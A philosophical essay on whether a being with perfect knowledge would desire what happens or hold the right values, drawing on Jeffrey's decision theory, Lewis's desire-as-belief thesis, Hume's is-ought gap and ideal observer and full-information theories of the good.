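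A critic who denies only that perfect knowledge brings events into agreement with the will need not reject any of these premises. A believer who accepts them all can also deny this, since the premises include the maker's power as well as its knowledge.

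## Does the theory of rational choice tie desires to beliefs?

The standard theory of rational choice gives some support to the doubt that knowledge alone can bring the will into agreement with events. Decision theorists represent an agent's beliefs with one set of numbers and the agent's desires with another.

### Probabilities and utilities

Suppose a surgeon is treating a girl with an infection that, unlike the fever in the earlier example, may be curable. If the surgeon operates, the girl has an 80 percent chance of a full recovery and a 20 percent chance of dying. If the surgeon gives her a drug instead, the girl will live but has a 50 percent chance of losing her hearing. The surgeon assigns a utility of 10 to a full recovery, 4 to survival with deafness and 0 to death. To find the expected utility of each option, she multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds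 up the products. The operation scores 8 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) and the drug scores 7 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4), so she should operate.

She could change her mind in two ways. If she came to think the risk of death was 40 percent, the operation would score only 6. If she kept the same beliefs but came to see deafness as a smaller loss, with a utility of 8, the drug would score 9. Probabilities represent her beliefs and utilities represent her desires, and either can change while the other stays the same.

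Utility is not the same as pleasure. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a mother who knowingly takes on hardships for her children. Her choice may have the highest utility for her even though it makes her life worse.

The theory's axioms require an agent to be consistent. If the surgeon prefers recovery to deafness and deafness to death, she must prefer recovery to death, and her probabilities must add up to one. The axioms don't require her to prefer any particular outcome, or the outcomes she thinks likely.

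Now return to the child whose fever nobody can cure. Suppose that the being at the bedside has a companion, a cousin who will inherit the family's farm if she dies and who cares about nothing else. He is as well informed as the being, but they rank three possible worlds in opposite orders:

| World | Utility for the being | Utility for the cousin |
|---|---|---|
| The child recovers fully | 10 | 0 |
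| She survives but loses her hearing | 4 | 6 |
| She dies | 0 | 10 |

The being and the cousin both give the third world a probability of 1 and the others a probability of 0. Both satisfy the axioms, and neither is wrong about what will happen. Yet the being is sorry and the cousin is glad, because the actual world is the worst of the three by the being's ranking and the best by the cousin's.

So an agent can be consistent and know exactly what will happen without wanting it. This doesn't show that the two sets of desires are equally good. Logic can show that a person's opinions contradict each other, but usually not which of them are true, and decision theory has a similar limit. Someone could hold that the cousin is consistent but his desires are mistaken, and the axioms would neither rule this out nor support it.

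### Good news and bad news

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey extended the theory from choices to anything that might be true, including things nobody can affect. "The child survives" could be true in several ways. Its desirability is the average utility of those ways, with the more likely ones counting for more:

Des(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A)

Here V(w) is the utility of a world w, P(w | A) is the probability of that world given that A is true, and Σ means that we add up the results for all worlds.

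Suppose the child's mother has the same utilities as the being but doesn't know what will happen. She thinks a full recovery has a probability of 1/2, and deafness and death 1/4 each. Given that the child survives, recovery has a probability of 2/3 and deafness 1/3, so survival has a desirability of 8. Death has a desirability of 0. The tautology "she will survive or she won't" has a desirability of 6, the probability-weighted average of all three worlds.

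A tautology is no news to anyone, so Jeffrey set its desirability at zero. If we do the same by subtracting 6 from every score, survival scores +2 and death −6. As Bradley and Stefánsson report in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey that these numbers measure how welcome the news would be. Survival is only mildly good news because the mother already thought it likely. If she thought it 99 percent likely, with recovery still twice as likely as deafness, survival would score +0.08 and death −7.92. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that most people would hardly react if told they will survive the day, but would be devastated if told they won't.

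The being is already certain that the child will die. Given any truth, the probability of the actual world is still 1, so every truth has the same desirability as that world. "The child dies" therefore scores the same as "the doctor is kind to her" and "two and two make four". On Jeffrey's scale, they all score zero. False propositions have no score, because the usual definition of P(w | A) divides by the probability of A, which is zero when A is false.

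The cousin's scores are the same as the being's. Both already know everything that is true, so no truth is good or bad news to either of them. Jeffrey's numbers no longer show that one is glad and the other sorry.

### Can one want what one knows to be so?

Jeffrey concluded that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with Plato's *Symposium*, in which Socrates says that people desire only what they lack. Healthy people say they want to be healthy, but Socrates answers that they want future health, which they do not yet have. On Jeffrey's view, an all-knowing being could not want even that, because it would already know whether its health would last.

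If this is right, the conformity claim fails, because a being that knew everything would desire none of what happened. But the argument relies on a narrow sense of "desire". A woman whose daughter has just recovered from an illness no longer hopes for the recovery and wouldn't pay for a cure that has already worked. Yet she would refuse any offer to undo the recovery, because she still wishes for her daughter to be well.

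Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, argues that the dispute is partly about how to label a scale. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, with utilities of +1 and −1, and an agent learns that the second is actual. If we keep the utilities of the worlds fixed, the second still scores −1. If we reset the scale so that tautologies score 0, the second scores 0. We can't do both, but Schwarz thinks arguing over which is correct is like arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

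Richard Bradley and James Joyce have disagreed about which measure is more useful. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, favors measuring the difference that something makes once we take something else for granted:

V(B | A) = V(A and B) − V(A)

Bradley measures the desirability of B given A by what B adds once A is taken for granted. If two prizes are worth five dollars each to you and you already have one, it makes sense to pay five dollars for the other, not ten. Joyce prefers to measure the desirability of the whole situation in which A and B are both true. Once we take the child's death for granted, "she dies" scores zero on Bradley's measure because it adds nothing, but on Joyce's it scores as badly as the world in which she dies. Bradley accepts that both ideas make sense.

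Neither measure changes how the being ranks the worlds. Bradley and Stefánsson say that learning something can change its desirability without changing the underlying ranking. But they state this only for worlds with nonzero probability, and the being gives all but one world a probability of zero. Its ranking of the others has to come from the utilities V(w), which don't depend on probability. On the standard picture, as Bradley and List (2009) describe it in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, how much an agent desires a fully specified world is independent of what the agent believes.

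The being can meaningfully rank worlds that it knows are not actual, even though it will never get to choose between them, because we can still ask whether it would cure the child if it could. If it once knew less, its earlier choices may also have shown that it preferred her recovery, and learning that she will die need not change that preference. So the wish can survive even though Jeffrey's measure no longer detects it.

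### Wanting one's beliefs to be true

There is another way to argue from belief to desire. Rational people want to avoid error, and this might seem to mean that they want the world to be as they believe it is. In *A Puzzle About Desire*, Wrenn sets out some plausible principles that seem to have this result. For the being at the bedside, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The being believes that the child will die, and knows that it believes this.
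2. It wants to believe this only if it is true. In other words, it wants it to be the case that if it believes she will die, she will die.
3. If someone wants a conditional to be true and knows that its "if" part is true, they want its "then" part to be true.
4. So the being wants the child to die.

The same reasoning would apply to everything else the being knows, so the conformity claim would follow from complete knowledge and a desire not to be mistaken. Wrenn thinks the puzzle is surprisingly hard to solve, even with the decision theorist's conception of desire. One way to avoid it is to say that we always want one thing rather than another, but Wrenn finds this idea too undeveloped to be fully convincing.

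Asking "rather than what?" helps here. Other things being equal, the being would rather be right than wrong. But if its belief that the child will die were wrong, she would live. A mother who expects her child to die usually hopes she is mistaken, because she cares much more about her child than about the accuracy of her beliefs. So the second step is true only if it describes a desire that other desires can outweigh. It then supports only the much weaker conclusion that the being has one small reason to welcome the death. The being may still wish, all things considered, that the child would live.

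### Desire as a belief about the good

The axioms of decision theory allow any ranking of worlds, but we could add a rule that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. David Lewis named this the "desire-as-belief thesis" in 1988. If it were true, an all-knowing being would want whatever it knew to be good, which is a link that the right-values claim needs. Lewis, who accepted the Humean theory of motivation, stated the thesis on behalf of an opponent and tried to refute it. He simplified his argument in 1996.

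Suppose a town is considering whether to build a dam. Let A be "the town builds the dam" and G be "it would be good for the town to build the dam". If we measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis says that a resident's desire for A equals her probability for G:

V(A) = P(G)

Lewis also assumed that learning A does not change how much one desires A, an assumption his critics call Invariance. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, it must also hold after the resident learns A, when her probability for G becomes P(G | A). So P(G) must equal P(G | A), which means A and G must be independent.

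Suppose A and G are independent and she gives each a probability of 1/2. The four possibilities (both true, only A, only G, neither) then have a probability of 1/4 each. A trustworthy friend who knows whether each is true tells her only that at least one of them is. She rules out "neither", and the probability of each remaining possibility rises to 1/3. G is true in two of the three, so its probability is now 2/3. But A is also true in two of them, and G is true in only one of those, so P(G | A) is still 1/2.

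According to the thesis, her desire for the dam should now be 2/3. If she then learned that the town was building it, her desire should fall to 1/2, but Invariance requires it to stay the same. To satisfy both the thesis and Invariance, she would have to stop revising her beliefs in the standard way. Lewis thought it was better to give up the thesis. Hájek and Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that saying desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the two numbers can differ greatly.

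### Ways of keeping the link

In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), Price proposed that a person's desire for A should match her probability for G given A. In the example, that probability is 1/2 throughout, so the conflict disappears. According to Campbell's reconstruction in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), Lewis replied that Price's proposal amounts to saying that there is a single proposition, roughly "something objectively good happens", and that every rational person desires things to the extent that they make it likely. This ties desire to belief, but it gives all rational people the same ultimate aim. Lewis complained that this was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

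A defender of the right-values claim might be happy with the form Lewis disliked, because two all-knowing beings would then want the same things. But Campbell thinks Price could allow each person her own version of the proposition. The cousin's might be "I get the farm", and he would then satisfy Price's rule by wanting the child to die. The version on which everyone shares one proposition may also have a formal problem. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that this version is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

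Campbell also raises his own objection to Lewis, arguing that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, the probability of "A is good" must always equal the probability of a good outcome given A. A and G would then not be logically separate, though Lewis's example assumes they are. Lewis could reply, as he had argued in earlier work on "if" sentences, that no proposition's probability can systematically match a conditional probability. Campbell answers that this would be a different and controversial argument against the thesis.

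Hájek and Pettit suggest that the meaning of "good" may depend on the speaker's state of mind. If "the dam would be good" means roughly "I approve of the dam", the friend's message may change which proposition the sentence expresses. The resident's new desire must then match the probability of the new proposition, whereas 2/3 was the probability of the old one. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it made the thesis almost trivial. The suggestion also makes disagreement puzzling, because two people arguing about the dam would each be describing their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit reply that people can still learn from differences in attitude if they assume that their minds work alike and that such a difference means someone has made a mistake.

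On this reading, the being and the cousin could both satisfy the thesis, since each knows what it approves of. Hájek and Pettit describe another version that ties them more closely together. The right act for an agent might be the one that produces the most good by the agent's own estimate of the probabilities, where "good" means the same for everyone. Two all-knowing beings in the same situation would agree about the probabilities and so about which act was right. But this version assumes a common standard of goodness without establishing that there is one.

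Bradley and List reply by separating facts from values. They treat each possible world as a complete description of the facts paired with a complete account of what is good. If an agent's beliefs about the two are independent, learning an ordinary fact never changes her beliefs about what is good, and the thesis and Invariance can both be true. The friend's message causes trouble because it concerns both facts and values. Bradley and List say that in such cases we should expect learning A to affect how much someone desires it, so we no longer have any reason to insist on Invariance.

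This seems right about the dam. After the friend's message, the resident has more reason to think that the dam would be good. If she then learns that the town is building it, that alone is enough to explain why the message was true, and she loses the extra reason. It would be strange if her desire could not change as well.

Lewis argued for Invariance on the ground that a complete description of a possible world includes what is good there, so one's actual opinions about goodness make no difference to the world's value. He imagined a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever, and said he would have to value it highly, although he gave it almost no chance of being actual. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires each description to include whether it is itself good, and that someone can believe the desire-as-belief thesis without accepting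 such descriptions.

They reject the simple thesis for a different reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. But if desirability is just the probability of being good, saving one has a desirability of almost 1, and saving both can't be twice that because no probability exceeds 1. For saving both to be about twice as desirable, you would have to be less than 50 percent confident that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, your confidence could be no higher than one in six.

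The thesis therefore has to allow for degrees of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person desires a thing as much as she expects it to be good, where the expectation is an average over how good it might be. He argued that this is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, provided that the meaning of the statements about value can vary. Nissan-Rozen directs his triviality result at Broome's proposal too.

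### A being with nothing left to learn

Lewis's contradiction can't arise for an all-knowing being because, unlike the resident in the example, the being is certain whether A and G are true. If A is true, the being already gives it a probability of 1, so P(G | A) is the same as P(G). No later message could make them differ, because the being already knows anything it could learn from a true message.

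The thesis has a different problem in this case. Lewis's critics do not seem to discuss it in these terms, but it follows from Jeffrey's formula:

1. For a being that is certain of one world, every truth has the same desirability.
2. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, the desirability of a proposition equals the probability that it is good.
3. So the being gives every truth the same probability of being good.
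4. Since the being is certain of everything, that probability is either 1 for all truths or 0 for all of them.

Either everything that happens is good, or nothing is. The child's death would be good if and only if the doctor's kindness to her was. If goodness came in degrees, as Broome allows, every truth would be equally good. The closest published result may be the one stated in the title of *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, a 1995 paper by Arló Costa, Collins and Levi. An all-knowing being is as opinionated as possible, and on Jeffrey's measure it is also indifferent between all truths.

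This result follows from reading desirability as news value, and it gives us no reason to think that all truths really are equally good. Once only one world is left, Jeffrey's formula gives each truth the score of that whole world, including both the death and the kindness. The result would be harmless if "A is good" meant only that the world in which A is true is good. But when we call the child's death bad, we usually mean that things would have been better if she had lived. To judge that, the being has to compare the actual world with one it knows is not actual.

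Causal decision theorists use a measure that allows this comparison. Schwarz explains that they evaluate an option by what would happen if it were true, whereas Jeffrey's formula uses what is probable given that it is true. The being can therefore consider what would have happened if the child had lived, even though it gives her survival a probability of zero. If she would have recovered fully, her survival scores 10 and her death scores 0. If the doctor had been unkind, the world would have been slightly worse, so his kindness counts as good.

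The cousin can make the same comparison using his own utilities, which are 0 for the child's survival and 10 for her death. If Broome is right about desire, and there is one measure of goodness that both of them know, at least one of them is irrational. But we cannot determine from the theory of rational choice whether such a measure exists.

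## Do all the facts include facts about what is good?

The being at the bedside is sorry that the child will die, and her cousin is glad. If it is a fact that her death is bad, a being that knows everything knows that it is bad. If there is no such fact, the two of them could know everything and differ only in what they want. People who think that someone could know all the facts without knowing what is good usually rely on a single paragraph by David Hume.

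### What Hume claimed

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that other writers began by proving that God exists, or by describing human affairs, in sentences that used "is", then switched without warning to sentences that used "ought". He said that "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers needed to explain how they could deduce it from entirely different relations, a deduction that he said "seems altogether inconceivable".

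Philosophers now call this the is-ought gap. Statements about what is the case do not by themselves entail any statement about what ought to be. For example, "God wills that the child die, so her parents ought to accept her death" is not valid without the further premise that people ought to accept what God wills. The Stoic argument for wanting what happens avoided this problem, because one of its premises was that a part *should* prefer the good of the whole to its own.

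The gap between "is" and "ought" limits what can be inferred, but it does not imply that there are no moral facts. Several philosophers who believed in moral facts accepted it. *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden, 1989) mentions Ralph Cudworth, who made the point before Hume, and Thomas Reid, who welcomed it afterwards. Pigden also compares "ought" with "hedgehog". Nobody can deduce a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, but this is no reason to doubt that hedgehogs exist.

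Hume made a separate argument against moral facts. He asked his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact they call vice. He said they would find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, until they looked into themselves and found a feeling of disapproval. Someone could reject this argument and still accept the gap.

### Knowing without deducing

A being that knew every non-moral truth and nothing else would know how a child's fatal fever will progress, how frightened she is and how long her parents will grieve. If Hume is right, it couldn't deduce from any of this that her death is bad.

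In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell discusses a similar case that David Lewis invented. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", but neither can deduce which god he is. There is still a truth about which god each one is, so there is something each doesn't know.

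An omniscient being is in a different position. If it is true that the child's death is bad, the being knows this and has no need to deduce it from anything else. The following argument therefore fails:

1. An omniscient being knows all the facts.
2. Nobody can deduce what is good from the facts.
3. So an omniscient being might not know what is good.

"The facts" means every truth in the first premise, but only the non-moral truths in the second.

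An omniscient being has moral knowledge only if there are moral truths to know. If there are none, it can lack moral knowledge and still know everything, just as being unable to name the largest prime number is not ignorance, because there is no such number.

Many philosophers think that the moral facts depend on the non-moral ones, so that two deaths alike in every non-moral respect could not differ in whether they were bad. Pigden (2025) points out in a review of *Barriers to Entailment* that a principle connecting the two kinds of fact would not be a truth of logic, even if it held necessarily. A being that knew only the non-moral facts would therefore have to know the principle as well before it could work out that a death was bad.

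### Tea-drinking and New Zealanders

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, had defended the gap in a book of 1949. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, changed his mind and offered counterexamples. One of them begins like this:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The inference is valid, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. If the conclusion is a moral statement, Prior has derived a moral statement from a non-moral one. If it is not, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and deduce that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. That is certainly a moral statement, so this second inference also derives a moral statement from non-moral ones.

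The argument looks like a trick, and logicians have tried to say exactly what is wrong with it. Pigden noticed that the first inference stays valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs". He called such expressions vacuous and proved that in standard predicate logic, a term missing from the premises can appear in the conclusion only vacuously. His proof assumes that "ought" is not a logical word like "not" or "all". In 1997, Gerhard Schurz proved a version that allows "ought" to be one. Pigden illustrates Schurz's result in *Hume on Is and Ought*: if we could deduce from non-moral premises a conclusion containing the claim that we ought to smite the godless, we could equally deduce one saying that we ought to smite the godly.

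Russell's solution uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Suppose that some of these worlds count as ideal, and that something ought to be so if it is so in all the ideal worlds. Russell calls a statement normative if changing only which worlds count as ideal could make it go from true to false. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is not normative, because its truth doesn't depend on which worlds are ideal. She proves that non-normative premises cannot entail a normative conclusion unless the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion will stay true whichever worlds count as ideal.

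Prior's first inference falls under the exception because, as long as tea-drinking is common in England, "tea-drinking is common or New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true whatever the ideals are. His second inference has normative premises because, if tea-drinking is not common, the truth of the "or" statement depends entirely on which worlds are ideal.

The exception also covers an inference that applies to the dying child. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that nobody can cure the child implies that nobody ought to cure her. In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that this seems to derive a moral conclusion from a non-moral premise. Russell accepts the inference. If the child recovers in no possible world, she recovers in no ideal world, however we choose the ideal ones. So the being may be able to infer from the non-moral facts that it has no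 duty to cure her, but it can't infer from them whether her death is bad.

A stranger result follows if only one world is possible, as some commentators think Spinoza believed. That world would have to be the ideal one, so everything in it, including the child's death, would be as it ought to be. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected to an earlier version of the theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". This inference is valid in Russell's system and falls under the exception.

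This does not prove that whoever understands necessity should approve of whatever happens, although it may seem to at first. If only one world is possible, it is both the best and the worst possible world. A parent who learned that no other world was possible would therefore have no new reason to think well of this one. Pigden distrusts logics of this kind for a related reason. They imply that we are obliged to keep tautologies true.

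Russell (2023) argues in *Barriers to Entailment* that the case for Hume's gap is as strong as the case for several similar limits that hardly anyone disputes. One of these is that nobody can deduce a general truth from particular ones. A list of black ravens, however long, does not entail that all ravens are black, because there might be another raven that is not. Pigden's review argues that the gap gives us no reason to say that moral statements are neither true nor false, since nobody concludes this about general statements. If all ravens are black, an omniscient being knows that they are, whether or not it could have deduced this from a list.

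### Jones's promise

The best-known attempt to cross the gap without a logical trick is by Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. In outline, his argument was:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay him.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

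Searle added premises to connect the steps. One was that Jones was speaking seriously, and was not hypnotized or acting in a play. Others were that to promise is, by definition, to place oneself under an obligation, and that people ought to do what they are obliged to do, other things being equal. Searle said none of these premises was a moral one. He thought that asking whether people ought to keep their promises was like asking whether triangles have three sides.

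One objection concerns the phrase "other things being equal". If Jones needs the money to save a relative's life, perhaps he ought not to pay Smith. James and Judith Thomson argued in 1964 that we can rule out such cases only with the moral premise that nothing outweighs the promise. Searle answered that we could move the phrase into the conclusion, which would then be that Jones ought to pay, other things being equal. Pigden agrees that this would still be a moral conclusion.

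The standard reply, from R. M. Hare, is more damaging. Pigden explains it with chess. If Carlsen puts Anand in check, Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, but only according to the rules of chess. Similarly, Searle's premises show only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, we need the premise that people ought to follow those rules.

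Searle considered the related objection that an anthropologist could describe the whole practice of promising and conclude only that, according to these people, Jones ought to pay. He answered that this second argument doesn't make the first one invalid. He also distinguished questions asked within the practice from questions about whether to have it at all. But someone can understand a practice perfectly and still ask whether to be bound by it. Under the old code of honor, a gentleman challenged to a duel ought to fight. We can know that the code required this and still believe that he ought to have stayed at home.

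Suppose the being at the bedside has promised the child that it will stay with her. It can learn from the non-moral facts that the practice of promising requires it to stay, and that the law gives the cousin the farm. But it cannot learn from these two facts whether breaking the promise would be wrong or whether the law is just.

Searle's argument relies on the meanings of words, as does the inference from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife." Pigden points out that this inference is not valid by logic alone. So even if Searle's argument had succeeded, the gap between "is" and "ought" would still have held as a claim about logic. The stronger claim, that no definition connects moral words with non-moral ones, needs a separate defense.

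### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions of "good" in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone says that "good" means "pleasant". We can then ask, "This is pleasant, but is it good?" People who understand both words can still wonder about the answer, so the question is open. If the two words meant the same, the question would be as pointless as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" Moore thought every proposed definition of "good" would fail this test, and he concluded that goodness is a simple property, distinct from any that the natural sciences study.

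The usual reply is that two words can differ in meaning and still stand for the same thing. Someone who has never studied chemistry can understand the question "This is water, but is it H2O?" without knowing the answer, even though water is H2O. Chemists discovered this by experiment, and could not have discovered it just by thinking about what "water" means. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even if we could not learn which one from the meaning of "good". Pigden thinks that this possibility blocks Moore's last step, and that Moore could reach his conclusion only by relying on "a naive and dubious Platonism".

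The reply shows that such an identity is possible, but not that there is one. Chemists had samples of water to test, but it is much less clear what experiment could show that goodness is pleasure rather than, say, getting what one wants. Two people might agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether a painless death in one's sleep is bad. A naturalist could answer that we should accept whichever identity makes the best sense of our considered moral judgments, though people who start with different judgments may then accept different identities.

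If goodness is a natural property, an omniscient being knows which one and needs no method for finding out. It can also see that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning without wondering whether everything pleasant is good.

### What is there to know?

Whether an omniscient being knows that the child's death is bad depends on which theory of morality is correct.

| View | How it treats "The child's death is bad" | What an omniscient being knows |
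|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | True; badness is a natural property, such as causing suffering or loss | That the death is bad, and which natural property badness is |
| Non-naturalist realism | True; badness is a further property, distinct from all natural ones | The natural facts, and also that the death is bad |
| Relativism | True by some standards and false by others | What is bad by each standard; no standard is the correct one |
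| Expressivism | Expresses disapproval and does not describe a fact | Who disapproves of the death and why; there is no further fact about badness |
| Error theory | An attempt to describe a moral fact; false, because there are none | That nothing is good or bad |

On both kinds of realism, knowing all the facts includes knowing what is good. They differ over a being that knows only the natural facts, described in natural terms. Non-naturalists say such a being is missing a fact. Naturalists can say that it already knows the fact that makes the death bad but may not recognize it as badness, just as someone might know a glass contains H2O without knowing that it contains water. One naturalist proposal is that what is good for people is whatever they would want if fully informed.

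According to relativism, moral truths are somewhat like "I am in the hospital", which is true from Jones's point of view but not from everyone's. An omniscient being can know that the child's death is good by the cousin's standards without approving of the death.

Hume's own words suggest a view of this kind. He wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that you feel blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes the statement a report about you, which an omniscient being could check. But Hume would not have counted the cousin's gladness as moral approval, because he thought a feeling is moral only when we consider someone's character in general, without regard to our own interests, and the cousin is thinking about the farm. If everyone who set their interests aside had the same feelings, people would agree about right and wrong. Hume thought human moral feelings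 were very deeply rooted, but he denied that we could prove in advance that the same morality would bind every rational mind.

Some expressivists would object to the last column of the table. They hold that saying "It is true that the death is bad" is just another way of saying that the death is bad, so they can say that an omniscient being knows it is bad. But in saying so, they express their own disapproval and credit the being with sharing it. If the cousin sincerely approved of the death, he could say just as confidently that an omniscient being knows it is good. Neither side could use the being's omniscience to settle the argument, because each would be relying on its own attitude to decide what the being knows.

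If error theory is true, the being knows the death is not bad. This doesn't mean it thinks the death is acceptable, since that would also be a moral judgment. It can still wish that the child would live, because a wish doesn't have to rest on a moral belief.

### The missing premises

So the is-ought gap neither proves nor refutes the claim that a being who knew everything would have the right values. A defender of that claim needs moral realism, because a being can't learn what is worth wanting if there is no truth about it. Relativism is not enough, because under it the being would know everyone's standards but have no reason to prefer those of the child's parents to those of the cousin. Kant thought that the difference between "is" and "ought" would disappear for a perfect mind, but he too took the moral law for granted.

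A critic who relies on the gap needs the opposite premise, that there are no moral truths beyond what people's standards and attitudes supply. Hume's remark about murder is an argument for this, but his remark about "is" and "ought" is not.

A critic could also accept moral realism but deny that knowing what is good makes anyone want it. Hume wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". The cousin might know that the child's death is bad and still look forward to owning the farm.

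## Would fully informed people want the same things?

Some philosophers define what is good by what people would want if they knew all the other facts. If they are right, a fully informed person by definition wants what is good, so the right-values claim looks easy to prove. But the proof would be worth little if fully informed people could want opposite things, as the being at the bedside and the cousin seem to.

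### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that every "ideal observer" would approve of it. He gave this observer six traits:

- It knows every non-moral fact.
- It is "omnipercipient", which means that it can vividly imagine all of those facts, including how everyone involved feels.
- It is disinterested, so it doesn't favor anyone merely for being that particular person.
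- It is dispassionate, and feels no love, jealousy or hatred towards particular people.
- It is consistent, and always reacts to the same act in the same way.
- In every other respect it is a normal human being.

According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made his definition circular. We would then need to know which acts were right before we could say what the observer knew.

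Firth took the other traits from the way people choose and criticize moral judges. Knowing everything about a theft would not make a judge fit to try her own brother for it. The cousin is fully informed, but he is not disinterested, because he cares whether he gets the farm. The child's mother is also excluded, because she is not dispassionate and might give her daughter the last dose of a medicine that another child needs more. An inconsistent observer might approve of a lie one day and condemn it the next, and the definition would then not settle whether the lie was wrong.

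Being disinterested, dispassionate and consistent does not make Firth's ideal observer kind. A being could have all three traits and still enjoy suffering, no matter whose it is. Firth's definition excludes such a being only because it is not a normal human being. Even normal human beings who met all the other conditions might disagree. If some ideal observers approved of an act and others condemned it, the act would be neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition.

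### Brandt and Railton

Firth's theory is about right and wrong, whereas Richard Brandt and Peter Railton asked what is good for a particular person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt described a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy", which a person can do without a therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without praise, blame or pressure from anyone. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process.

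*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Under Brandt's procedure, she would picture the evenings they would actually have together each time the wish returned. If she wanted the marriage because she imagined a happy one, the wish should fade.

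The cousin, by contrast, already knows how frightened the child is, how her parents will grieve and what running a farm is like. He could picture the child's fear every morning for a year and still want the farm, because picturing it doesn't make the farm less attractive to him. If so, his desire is rational in Brandt's sense.

A fully informed person doesn't always want what would be good for an uninformed one. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but if she knew everything, she would already know the time. The example comes from *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for working out what people would want if they knew more.) Railton avoided the problem by asking what a person's fully informed self would want for the person as he actually is. In his 1986 example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and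 longs for a glass of milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him.

What this adviser wants for someone can differ from what the adviser wishes would happen. The mother's informed self might want her to stop hoping for a recovery, because the hope will only make the loss harder, and still wish the child could live. And if the cousin's informed self wants him to have the farm, it follows that the farm would be good for him, but not that the child's death would be good.

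### Can one mind judge every life?

Rosati (1995) observes in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that people often think they could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. This is plausible for Lonnie's choice of drink but less so for a choice between whole lives. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable.

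Sobel's argument relies on the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The philosopher L. A. Paul has since written about experiences that have these effects. As *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* explains, she calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it, and "personally transformative" if it changes you deeply, for example by changing your core preferences.

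The order in which a person learns about two ways of life may decide which one they prefer. Suppose a young woman could enter a strict convent or tour the world with a band. If she tours first, she will enter the convent missing the noise and the crowds, and she will never find out what it is like for a nun who has known little else. If she enters the convent first, touring may seem shallow to her in a way it would not have at eighteen.

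Sobel considered letting her forget each life before she began the next and recover all her memories at the end. But remembering the convent as a former musician may be very different from living there as a nun, so she might still misjudge it. He also thought the process might drive her insane. Or she might conclude that her ordinary self, who knows so little, would be better off dead, as people sometimes feel about surviving with severe brain damage. Even without these problems, her informed self might give different advice at thirty and at sixty.

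Some choices may have no stable answer. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Even if he knows this in advance, he can't tell from it which preference to trust.

Rosati had a different worry, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her article. A tactless person's informed self must be able to feel what her friends feel in order to understand how she hurts them. If the actual person lacks that empathy, she may not care what her informed self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. Rosati also doubted that the idea of a fully informed self makes sense. Such a self would have to take on very different personalities to appreciate both a sympathetic life and a stubbornly insensitive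 one, and it might then have no personality of its own on which to base a preference between them.

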